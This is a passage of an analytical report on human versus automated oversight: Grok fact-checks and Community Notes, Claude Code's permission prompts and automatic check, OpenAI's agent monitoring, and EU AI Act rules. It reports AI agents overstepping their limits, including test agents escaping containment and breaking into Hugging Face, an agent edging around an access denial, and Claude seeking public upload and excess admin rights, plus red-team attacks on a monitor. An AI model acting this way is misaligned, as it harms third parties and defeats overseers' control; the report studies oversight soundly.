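Supporters of prediction can argue that it gives more people a say. The first ten people to rate a note are volunteers who happened to see it, and many may follow the same account. A simulated jury can draw on raters from the whole programme, including those who are offline. Its verdicts are also based on real people's past ratings, so in a sense the community is still judging the note, and doing so faster.

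AI judges may also be better than people at some questions. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were each right about 85% of the time before reading any debate, when they hadn't been given a prior belief. People were right only 58% of the time after reading one. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the people, because about half of them started with a false belief by design, but it still makes it hard to argue that human verdicts are always more accurate.

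The opposing view is that a prediction leaves out the deliberation. A model trained on past ratings estimates how people would react from what they have tended to like, but people can change their minds when they see new evidence, as some did in both the debate experiments and the Habermas Machine trial. A simulated jury might have correctly predicted that one side would reject every note about Pratt's votes. But unless its training data included similar cases, it could not have found out whether an unusually credible source, such as the Trump administration's own prosecutor, would change that side's mind.

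People who trust Community Notes because other users choose the notes may not trust a forecast of what those users would have chosen. A system that published notes based on predictions alone would also collect fewer real ratings, so its model would have less new data to learn from and people would have fewer chances to notice its mistakes.

The case for prediction is strongest where mistakes are easy to correct. A platform can reasonably use a model to choose which notes raters see first, since a badly ranked note can still get ratings later. The model could also predict early on that raters are likely to deadlock, so the platform can send the claim to professional fact-checkers. Publishing a note before anyone has rated it is riskier, but might be justified if it warns of a fast-spreading scam and raters could quickly take the note down.

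Nobody sees the drafts a model discards, so discarding is harder to check than publishing, even though it seems safer. X's filters and deletion model already discard many drafts. A platform could test such systems by sending raters a random sample of the discarded drafts. If a model discarded 1,000 drafts a day, a 2% sample with ten ratings per draft would take 200 ratings a day and would show how often the model rejects notes that people would have approved.

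## Chatbots that give a verdict on the spot

Someone who doubts a post can ask a chatbot instead of waiting for raters. On X, a user replies to the post with a question such as "@grok is this true?", and Grok posts a public answer below it without anyone having to approve it first. In early 2026, the answer typically arrived within 59 seconds, according to Wack and Warren.

### Fast answers that few people see

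People use this feature a lot. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1.67 million English-language requests for fact-checks between February and September 2025, a figure they later revised to 1.56 million. The requests went to Grok and to Perplexity, another AI tool that answers questions on X. By March 2026, tens of thousands of users were asking Grok to check something every day, according to Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*

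The answers come later than the 59-second figure suggests, because someone first has to ask. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025 and found that requests to verify a post came a median of six hours after it went up. Community Notes were much slower. Among the posts in the data that got notes, the first note came after a median of 10 hours, and the first note to be shown came after a median of 21 hours. Under the six-hour halving rule, half of a post's views are still to come at six hours and about 9% at 21 hours.

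But Grok's answers mainly inform the person who asked, because few other people see them. The median reply in the study had 44 views, while X displays a note under the post itself. Suppose a post will get 100,000 views in total and 30 people ask Grok about it after six hours. At 44 views each, the replies would get about 1,300 views. A note that appeared after the usual 15 hours would get nearly 18,000. Some replies get far more than 44 views, so the real gap may be smaller.

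Grok has the advantage of answering questions about posts that never get a note. In Wack and Warren's data, it gave about 30 answers for every post with a shown note. It can also confirm that a post is true. X never displays notes that call a post accurate, although volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in this study.

People may also find it easier to correct someone through Grok, since fear of abuse could well discourage them from correcting others directly. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (2026) examined a small sample of 100 corrections. Personal attacks followed 72% of those that people wrote themselves and none of those made through Grok.

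### How often the verdicts are right

Grok agrees with professional fact-checkers only a little more than half of the time, but the professionals often disagree with each other too. In a sample of 100 posts, Renault, Mosleh and Rand found that Grok's replies matched a fact-checker's rating 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers matched each other 64.0% of the time. In a later version of their paper, which used 188 posts and three fact-checkers, the two rates were nearly equal. Grok 3 matched the fact-checkers 57.9% of the time, and they matched each other 59.3% of the time.

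Many posts mix accurate and misleading claims, and careful people can rate them differently, so these figures don't mean that Grok was wrong about 42% of the posts. Clear verdicts seem more reliable. When Wack and Warren had Perplexity check a sample of Grok's answers, it agreed with 84% of the "true" verdicts and 80% of the "false" ones, excluding claims it couldn't resolve. The two chatbots may share some mistakes, though, since they can draw on the same web pages.

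X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true. By a rough calculation, Grok had judged about one in five of these noted posts true. More than a third of the notes on the posts it judged true disputed only the framing or a detail, so they didn't contradict Grok's main verdict. Grok rarely copied a displayed note, because only about 6% of the noted posts had one before Grok was first asked about them.

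Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok for a fact-check, and the opposite was true of Perplexity. Both groups asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both chatbots were more likely to rate those posts inaccurate. Earlier studies with professional fact-checkers and crowds found the same pattern, so a slant specific to one chatbot probably doesn't explain it. Grok's verdicts varied little by topic, and the share it judged true ranged from 49% for religion and identity to 58% for science and climate.

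Chatbots do better on false stories that someone has already investigated. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots, including Grok, 30 questions based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The first page of search results left false stories unchallenged more often than the chatbots did, so someone who would otherwise use a search engine may be better off with a chatbot.

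Users often can't check how Grok reached its verdict. In Wack and Warren's study, only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence.

### Questions about voting

Chatbots also make mistakes about ordinary official information. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports a test of seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search summaries, before the US midterms. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

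Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer to one voting question in three, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. Across all the questions in the test, including those about candidates, Claude and Copilot together produced three-quarters of the clear errors. When the voting questions were asked in Spanish, 32% produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. These results are interim, and the group behind the test, Innovating for the Public Good, planned to publish its full methodology in early November.

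The test did not include Grok, and it used general questions from popular Google searches, not requests to check a post, so the 14% is not an error rate for fact-checks on X. But a chatbot that gives an outdated registration deadline could also wrongly "correct" a post that has the right one.

### Whether people believe the answers

People do change their minds in response to a chatbot's verdict. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault, Mosleh and Rand found that AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew the verdict came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

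Chatbots might reach some people who distrust fact-checkers. In September 2025, Hegemann showed 1,450 Republicans simulated social media posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump, most of which were false. Both AI checks and Community Notes reduced engagement with misleading posts more than independent fact-checkers did.

People can also believe wrong verdicts. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* tested an older model that correctly identified 90% of false headlines. The model's verdicts still didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, partly because people became less likely to believe true headlines that the model had labelled false.

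### The Boston footage

The false claim about the "No Kings" protest in Boston, described at the start, shows how a chatbot can spread an error that raters have stopped. The crowd gathered on 18 October 2025, and MSNBC broadcast aerial footage of it. Soon afterwards, Grok told users that the footage was from 2017.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 October 2025 | The protest takes place, and MSNBC broadcasts the footage |
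| 19 October, 8:14 a.m. | A commentator posts the clip on X as "fake footage" |
| 20 October, by 2:53 p.m. UK time | BBC Verify has reported that Grok's claim is false |
| Two days after its first wrong answers | Grok gives the correct year |

The Alaska Current (2025) reports that the commentator's claim came from Grok, and that Grok withdrew it within hours. The last row of the table comes from That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”*. Both accounts can be true if some users got the correct answer while others still got the wrong one. Although Grok had changed its answer, the commentator had not retracted the post when The Alaska Current published its article.

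Grok's later explanation for its mistake was that the clip resembled archived footage, but chatbots' explanations of their own errors are unreliable. PolitiFact (2025) found that some of Grok's replies repeated the claim from the AI-written draft note, which raters never approved.

A person could have dated the footage fairly easily. No copy existed online before October 2025, the trees looked different in footage of the 2017 march, and several local television stations had shown similar live pictures.

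### Breaking news, pictures and video

Chatbots are least reliable in the first hours of a crisis, when they can find little accurate reporting. After the Bondi Beach shooting in Sydney in December 2025, Grok repeatedly misidentified Ahmed al Ahmed, the man who had wrested a gun from an attacker. It also falsely claimed that a victim had staged his injuries, according to The Standard's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting*.

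A chatbot's answer about a video can depend on who asks and when. BOOM's *Grok Maps 3 Different 'Facts' For The Same Viral Video* describes footage of an attack on a school in Minab, Iran, around 1 March 2026. Within 24 hours, Grok had placed it in Pakistan in 2014, in Kabul in 2021 and, finally, in Iran. The British fact-checkers Full Fact found that Grok had also labelled a real photo of a fire in Glasgow as AI-generated.

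Journalists write about such cases because the chatbot failed, so the cases don't show how often chatbots fail. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) comes closer to measuring this by collecting Grok's replies about a single AI-made video of damage at Tel Aviv airport. Before the post had a Community Note, 31% of the replies said the video showed the airport. After the note appeared, Grok began citing it and its answers improved.

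Grok's quick answers depend partly on slower human work. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found that Grok gave some accurate answers about the Middle East conflict by citing professional fact-checkers such as Factnameh.

Instant answers might also lead people to do less of that work. In a study reported by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that note requests, contributors, new notes and ratings all fell below their previous trend in the three months after Grok's launch. Other changes at X could have contributed. Bobek and colleagues also found no significant link between the number of Grok prompts on a post and its chance of getting a note request or a helpful note. But if people ask Grok instead of writing or rating notes, Grok will have fewer notes to draw on.

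### Speed against accuracy

A mostly correct answer six hours after a post goes up can do more good than a better one the next day, when about 6% of the post's views are still to come. To get most of this benefit, X would have to show the chatbot's verdict to everyone who sees the post.

Suppose users question 100 posts, half of them false, and Grok classifies 80% of each half correctly. If X labelled every post that Grok classified as false, it would label 40 false posts and 10 true ones, so one label in five would be wrong. Community Notes, at the 7% rate above, would cover only three or four of the false posts.

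That could be a good trade for a fake cure that people might try right away, especially if the label were marked as unreviewed. It would be a bad trade for a video of a real attack, because a wrong label could persuade people that the victims were lying. The 80% figure is also probably too high for breaking news, where speed matters most.

A chatbot's mistakes can spread further than a volunteer's. A chatbot can give the same wrong answer to thousands of people before anyone notices, while a volunteer's bad draft normally stays hidden unless raters approve it.

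The company that runs the chatbot can also change its answers for everyone at once. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about HBO. Its developer, xAI, blamed an "unauthorized modification", according to DW. Angie Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, told AFP she was especially concerned about how Grok handled sensitive subjects after it received instructions to give pre-authorized answers, The Sun Malaysia reports.

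There is little sign that Elon Musk's company routinely tilts Grok's fact-checks in his favour. Mantzarlis found that Grok still relies on sources Musk has disparaged, such as Wikipedia and Reuters. But outsiders have less protection against slanted verdicts than they do with Community Notes. The user chooses the question, but the chatbot drafts, evaluates and publishes the answer without a vote that could block it.

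### When the chatbot is wrong

Users seem to have no formal way to appeal a verdict from Grok. They can reply with better evidence, and this sometimes works. Information Age reported that Grok's answers about Bondi Beach gradually improved after people repeatedly corrected it. When the publication asked xAI what caused the errors, it received an apparently automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies".

Publicity can help too. X's head of product has corrected Grok in public, and after NPR shared failed searches with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for those searches. But few users can get a journalist or an executive to take up their case.

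Even a successful correction may not reach the people who read the earlier answer. Grok's replies are public and X can see who asked for each one, so X could notify those users if it later displays a note that contradicts Grok's answer. In Wack and Warren's data, 83% of the notes that X eventually displayed appeared within a day of the first question, so many of these notices could arrive while the subject was still in the news.

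## People overseeing AI agents

An AI agent can delete files, send payments or publish private data before anyone has read what it did. People can oversee an agent by approving its actions beforehand or by reviewing them afterwards. Approval can prevent harm, but it makes the agent wait, and people soon stop reading what they approve. Review lets the agent keep working, so the damage depends on how quickly someone notices a problem.

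### One dangerous command among many

Most of the evidence on approval comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't show by itself whether people are paying attention, because if one prompt in 200 is dangerous, a perfectly careful user would still approve 99.5% of them. To test attention, Anthropic needed prompts that people clearly should reject. It hired 1,053 testers through an unnamed research vendor and gave them programming work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The vendor recorded whether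 the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

Human testers caught dangerous commands 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also did worse as a session went on, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check performed equally well throughout.

Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the check disagreed, which is enough to work out the full results:

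| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using the testers and the check together would have been barely better than using the check alone. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, so adding them would have lowered the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%. They caught about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, which suggests that both tended to miss the same commands.

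Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results when it announced that the automatic check would become the default on most plans. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command wiped the files. A developer with a month of unsaved work would probably read more closely. But people who know someone is evaluating them are usually more careful than people working alone. Tiredness may not explain the whole decline during a session, since the testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

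Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those that used the automatic check. This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment because users chose how to work and may have chosen differently for risky tasks. The comparison also relies on an AI model's grading of harm.

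In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. But he points out that the check still let 11% of the commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

Many users had already stopped approving every action. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of command. For these users, the automatic check adds some oversight where there was little or none.

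### How the automatic check works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the check in detail. In outline, it works like this:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect later.
2. For most other actions, a language model gives a quick verdict, to block or to allow, with instructions to block if in doubt.
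3. If the quick verdict is to block, the model looks at the action again and reasons in writing before it decides.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision returns to a person. If the agent is running with nobody there to ask, the program stops.

The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations of those actions. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't lead the model to make a bad decision.

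The slower second look reduces false alarms. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, the quick verdict alone would have wrongly blocked about 850, while the full check wrongly blocked about 40. But the second look also lets more dangerous actions through. It raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to go beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the full check's true miss rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

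In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent might overwrite the shared history of those changes, which the user never mentioned.

Users have an advantage in such cases because they know what they meant. The testers in the August study had little chance to use this advantage, since the planted commands were clearly dangerous whatever the task. The study measured whether people notice an obvious danger in a stream of routine requests. Compared with the check, people might do better at judging whether they wanted something done.

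Anthropic has since strengthened the check with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that wrote attacks to get past it. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The 17%, 11% and 7% miss rates come from different sets of dangerous actions, so they don't show a steady improvement.

Even a low miss rate can let through a lot of harm when agents take many actions. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day and one in a thousand is dangerous. A check that misses 11% would let through 11 dangerous actions a day. People who performed like the testers would let through about 86.

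Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems a business runs on), even though people in a study missed most of the dangerous commands. The advice makes more sense if such changes are rare and the reviewer knows the system well. But even when the dangerous command appeared early in a session, before many routine prompts, testers missed it about five times in six, so an ordinary permission prompt is probably not enough for these decisions. The reviewer would also need to know that the request is unusual, what it would change and whether anyone could undo it.

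### Fewer, larger decisions

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts, so people evidently do use their judgment when they have something substantial to review.

Plans also let people spend longer on each decision. Reviewing 100 prompts at 30 seconds each takes 50 minutes. In the same time, a person could spend ten minutes on each of five plans, which is long enough to ask questions and look things up.

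People also reject plans because they prefer another approach or forgot to mention a requirement, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous plans. A fair comparison would require hiding a dangerous step in some plans and counting how many people notice it. No one seems to have published such a test.

A plan can also leave out the risky step. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude was supposed to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and the automatic check stopped it. A plan written at the start would probably have mentioned only the internal drive, and a careful reader would have approved it. In another case, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. A plan that listed this step only as "set up billing access" would have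 looked fine.

It therefore seems sensible for people to set the goal and its limits, and for software to check each step against them. Claude Code already partly works this way. Users can add rules that the check will never override, such as one that no company code may leave the private repository. A person makes that decision once, with time to think, and software applies it to thousands of actions.

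A careless decision does more damage when it covers many actions. By June 2026, nearly half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a standing rule that let some commands run without their approval. Many of these rules allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. Anthropic's check ignores rules that broad, so the software now overrides some of the decisions people have made.

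### Watching instead of approving

People can also let an agent work and interrupt it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users move towards this approach as they gain experience. New users let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work Claude does between receiving a user's message and stopping.

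Anthropic concludes that these users still oversee the agent but do it differently. Users who approve every step can reject a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt, but those who approve nothing in advance have to step in while the agent is working.

The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% is weaker evidence of vigilance than it sounds. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns alone. Anthropic acknowledges that these users may also take on harder tasks, which would need more help. It found that the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, while 17% of interruptions were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of those corrections surely prevented damage, but most interruptions seem to be about getting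 the work done.

Short turns are easy to watch, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. But the length exceeded by one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, and few people will watch a screen for that long. People also seem to oversee agents less on harder tasks. Among businesses that build their own agents on Claude, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes misclassified actions with no human involvement as having some.

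An agent can reduce this problem by stopping to ask. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. A question directs a person to a particular decision, so they don't have to find it among hundreds of routine steps. This works only if the agent detects its own uncertainty. In the 52 cases Anthropic used to test its check, the agents had gone ahead with actions their users didn't want.

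Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's data appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If people approved only those, an agent that took 1,000 actions would produce eight approval requests. At 30 seconds each, they would take four minutes to review, compared with more than eight hours for all 1,000 actions. People would then have time to read each request properly. But software would have to identify the irreversible actions, and any that it misclassified would go ahead without approval.

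### Review after the action

OpenAI uses AI to review what its internal programming agents have done. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in the version OpenAI described in March 2026, the review came within 30 minutes of an interaction ending. A language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read the whole record, including the agent's written reasoning. It assigned a category and a severity, and alerted people to suspicious cases.

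This leaves people with little to read. Over five months, the system reviewed tens of millions of interactions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or about seven a day. Many came from OpenAI's own tests. A team can investigate seven cases a day thoroughly, whereas a single developer may get dozens or hundreds of permission prompts.

OpenAI could not say with confidence how many problems the system missed. The system flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, and others that they had not. But employees can report only what they notice, so this comparison cannot reveal problems that both they and the system missed.

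The 30 minutes also start when the interaction ends, not when the harmful action happens, so the delay can grow with the length of the session. If an agent takes a harmful action at the start of a ten-minute session, the review comes at most 40 minutes later. If the session lasts ten hours, the review can come ten and a half hours later. OpenAI hopes to shorten the delay and eventually to check some actions before they happen.

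Longer runs had already caused trouble by July 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after failures its earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI added monitoring of the entire run before restoring limited access.

Monitoring a whole run can reveal a pattern that no single action would. Tarre describes an agent that was denied access and tried to get around the restriction in small steps, none of which looked obviously wrong. A person approving the steps one at a time could have accepted them all. But monitoring has to begin while the agent is still working, or it will reveal the pattern only after the harm is done.

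OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a newer system with four automated layers before people respond. The system starts with probes, which check a model's internal activity for warning signs, and then uses AI reviewers and investigators. It is meant to let people intervene before an incident grows.

Extra layers save people's time, but each can discard a real problem. Suppose each layer examines only what the previous one flagged and passes on 90% of the dangerous cases it gets. After four layers, about 66% of those cases would reach a person. The 90% is invented, but losses can add up in this way, so a company needs to test the whole chain as well as each part. As with discarded draft notes, people could check a small sample of the dismissed cases.

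### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The dates below come from both companies' accounts.

| Date | Event |
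|---|---|
| Late May | OpenAI sees models escaping their test environment but lets the evaluation continue |
| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins, according to OpenAI |
| 9 July, 02:28 UTC | First action that Hugging Face later recovers |
| 11 July | The agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July, 14:14 UTC | Last recovered action; Hugging Face cuts off access that day |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
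| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert about unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

The source for the May entry is Constantin (2026), *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, and the source for the entry into production systems is Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The two starting dates in July may refer to the same evening, because 02:28 UTC on 9 July was the evening of 8 July in California.

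OpenAI did not learn what its agents had done until nine days after they entered Hugging Face's systems. By then, Hugging Face had detected and announced the break-in, and had stopped the agents a week earlier.

The delay is even longer when measured from the first warning, which came about six weeks before the attack. OpenAI has since admitted that some early signals could have led to a faster response. As with the Haifa video, early detection did little good because nobody acted on it in time.

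Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) counts about 17,600 recovered actions over just under 108 hours, according to the summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). That is an average of 163 an hour, or about 80 in the 30 minutes that OpenAI's March system allowed for a review. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. That is about 160 every half hour.

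These 80 or 160 actions did not each cause a separate harm. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed and that the agents spent only about two and a half of the four and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. The failures still mattered, because an agent that can replace a failed attempt within seconds will eventually find one that works.

The outcome would have depended heavily on when the 30 minutes started. Stopping the agents half an hour after the first recovered action would have prevented more than 99% of the recorded actions, while a review half an hour after the last action would have prevented none. The March system was for internal programming agents, not for cybersecurity tests, so it might not have covered these agents.

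AI also helped the defenders. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face first noticed the break-in through software that uses language models to sort security alerts. AI then analysed the attackers' log in hours instead of the usual days. The company had first tried commercial models for this analysis, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to a model it could run on its own computers.

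The agents did much of their work inside Hugging Face over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week. This shortens the wait for a person to look, a delay that did not depend on how fast software could detect the problem.

### Could people have approved every action?

The number of actions would not have been the main obstacle. At 30 seconds each, 17,600 approvals would have taken about 147 hours. Spread over 108 hours, that would have required an average of fewer than two people working at a time, though the busiest day would have needed three.

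A long attack also gives reviewers many chances to notice something. If a person catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, and each catch is independent of the others, the chance of missing 20 in a row is about 5%. Testers who had already seen 50 prompts caught 5%, which raises the chance of missing all 20 to 36%. So even poor reviewers might have stopped the attack early if they could have halted all the agents as soon as they caught one bad action.

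In practice the chances are not independent, because someone who has started to click "approve" without reading will probably miss the next command too. The actions in a real attack may also look much less alarming than a command that researchers chose because it was clearly dangerous. Approval works only while the agent has to ask for it. These agents had left the environment that was supposed to contain them, so a permission prompt inside it could not have controlled what they did elsewhere.

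Human approval is most useful before an agent gets access to something valuable, such as the open internet or a set of passwords. These decisions are few, and they limit everything the agent can do later. Approval is also useful before irreversible actions, such as payments.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many systems used in hiring, lending, education, policing and critical infrastructure. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, spot problems, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with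 the right training and authority.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these systems. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 move it to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The duty does not cover most uses of programming agents, because writing software is not in itself a high-risk use. It would normally cover an agent that sorts job applications. If such an agent proposed 400 rejections a day and a recruiter spent 30 seconds approving each one, the approvals would take over three hours a day, and the recruiter would finish the fiftieth after 25 minutes.

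The Act requires oversight to suit a system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used, but does not generally require a person to approve each action. The rules are stricter for systems that identify people from a distance, for example by matching faces in camera footage. In most such cases, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A second reviewer helps, but two weak reviewers would still miss most errors. If each independently caught 13.6% of errors, together they would catch about 25%.

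Approval at this pace probably would not meet the duty by itself. The recruiter could formally reject any proposal, which meets part of Article 14. But the article also requires that people can oversee the system *effectively*, and a review that catches one error in seven, or one in twenty once the reviewer is tired, is hard to call effective. A developer's defence that the recruiter was free to read more carefully looks weak, because the law specifically mentions automation bias and the August study suggests that most people will stop noticing problems over a long series of prompts. Hiring decisions differ from shell commands, though, and recruiters might do better than the testers did.

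An automatic check alone could not satisfy the duty either, because the Act requires oversight by people. A combination has a better chance. People would set the limits, software would compare each action with them, and people would decide the doubtful cases and keep the power to stop the system. For job applications, a recruiter might spend 200 minutes reading 40 borderline cases for five minutes each, instead of reading all 400 for 30 seconds each.

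In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic argues against rules that require a person to approve every action, because they would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. It suggests that regulators should instead ask whether people can monitor an agent and step in. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption, but its evidence on approval supports the argument against such rules.

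An organisation could test this with the August study's method. The employer in the example could add some plainly wrong rejections to the recruiter's queue and count how many the recruiter catches, before any reach an applicant. That would be much better evidence of effective oversight than a log showing that a person approved every decision.

Constantin reports that Europe's oversight rules may not cover the model that OpenAI blames for the Hugging Face break-in. According to Forlini, the model that led the attack was a prototype OpenAI used only internally, and the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 Sol, another model that took part.

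## Slowing the spread or the action, and repairing afterwards

A platform can slow the spread of a post, and a company can make an agent wait before it acts, instead of speeding up the correction. Under the six-hour halving rule, 18% of a post's views are still to come after 15 hours. If the platform cut the post's spread to a quarter of its normal pace after the first hour, 59% would still be to come. A note that still took 15 hours to write and rate would then reach more than three times as many viewers. This assumes that interest in the post lasts, but some of the delayed views would probably never happen.

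### Prompts before sharing

Designers use "friction" for features that deliberately make an action slower or harder. *Informative Integrity Frictions in Social Networks* (Garcia-Pueyo, Guthrie and colleagues, 2022) describes a friction that Facebook tested on people who tried to share links about Covid-19. After pressing "Share", they saw a message with some facts about the website and a link to Facebook's Covid-19 page. They could then continue or go back. A control group shared links as usual.

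Users abandoned 45.8% of these attempts to share, although they pressed "Go back" in only 4.5% of cases. In the other abandoned attempts they clicked outside the message, perhaps sometimes just to get rid of it. The effect also weakened with repetition, as it did with permission prompts for AI agents. Among people who saw the message at least ten times, the abandonment rate fell by 25 percentage points between the first time and the tenth, levelling off from about the fifth.

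The prompt reduced views of posts that fact-checkers had rated as misinformation by 5.25%, while views of all links fell by only 0.44%. Among health links, views of misinformation fell by 12.9% and views of all links by 1.5%. So the prompt seems to have discouraged people from sharing false links far more than others, even though it appeared on any link that mentioned Covid-19. The true effect is probably larger than the test measured, because many posts in the users' feeds came from friends who had not seen the prompt.

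Friction alone may reduce sharing without improving what people share. In *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media*, Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues (2023) simulated a network in which friction randomly stopped some reposts. People shared less, but the average quality of posts did not improve. Quality rose by more than a third when friction stopped one repost in ten and everyone it stopped learned to choose better posts. More friction brought no further gain, because it also stopped people from sharing the better posts. The model assumed this learning, so the simulation can't show whether real users would learn. The researchers proposed short quizzes about a platform's rules, but as of November 2025 they had not yet tested the idea in real-world settings (University of Copenhagen, 2025).

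### Limits on forwarding

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipients can read them, which makes it hard for the company to label false ones. It can still limit forwarding. In April 2020, WhatsApp introduced a limit on messages that had already been forwarded many times, so that users could forward them to only one chat at a time. Later that month, it reported a 70% drop in such messages, according to The Jakarta Post (2020). Earlier limits had reduced all forwarding by 25%.

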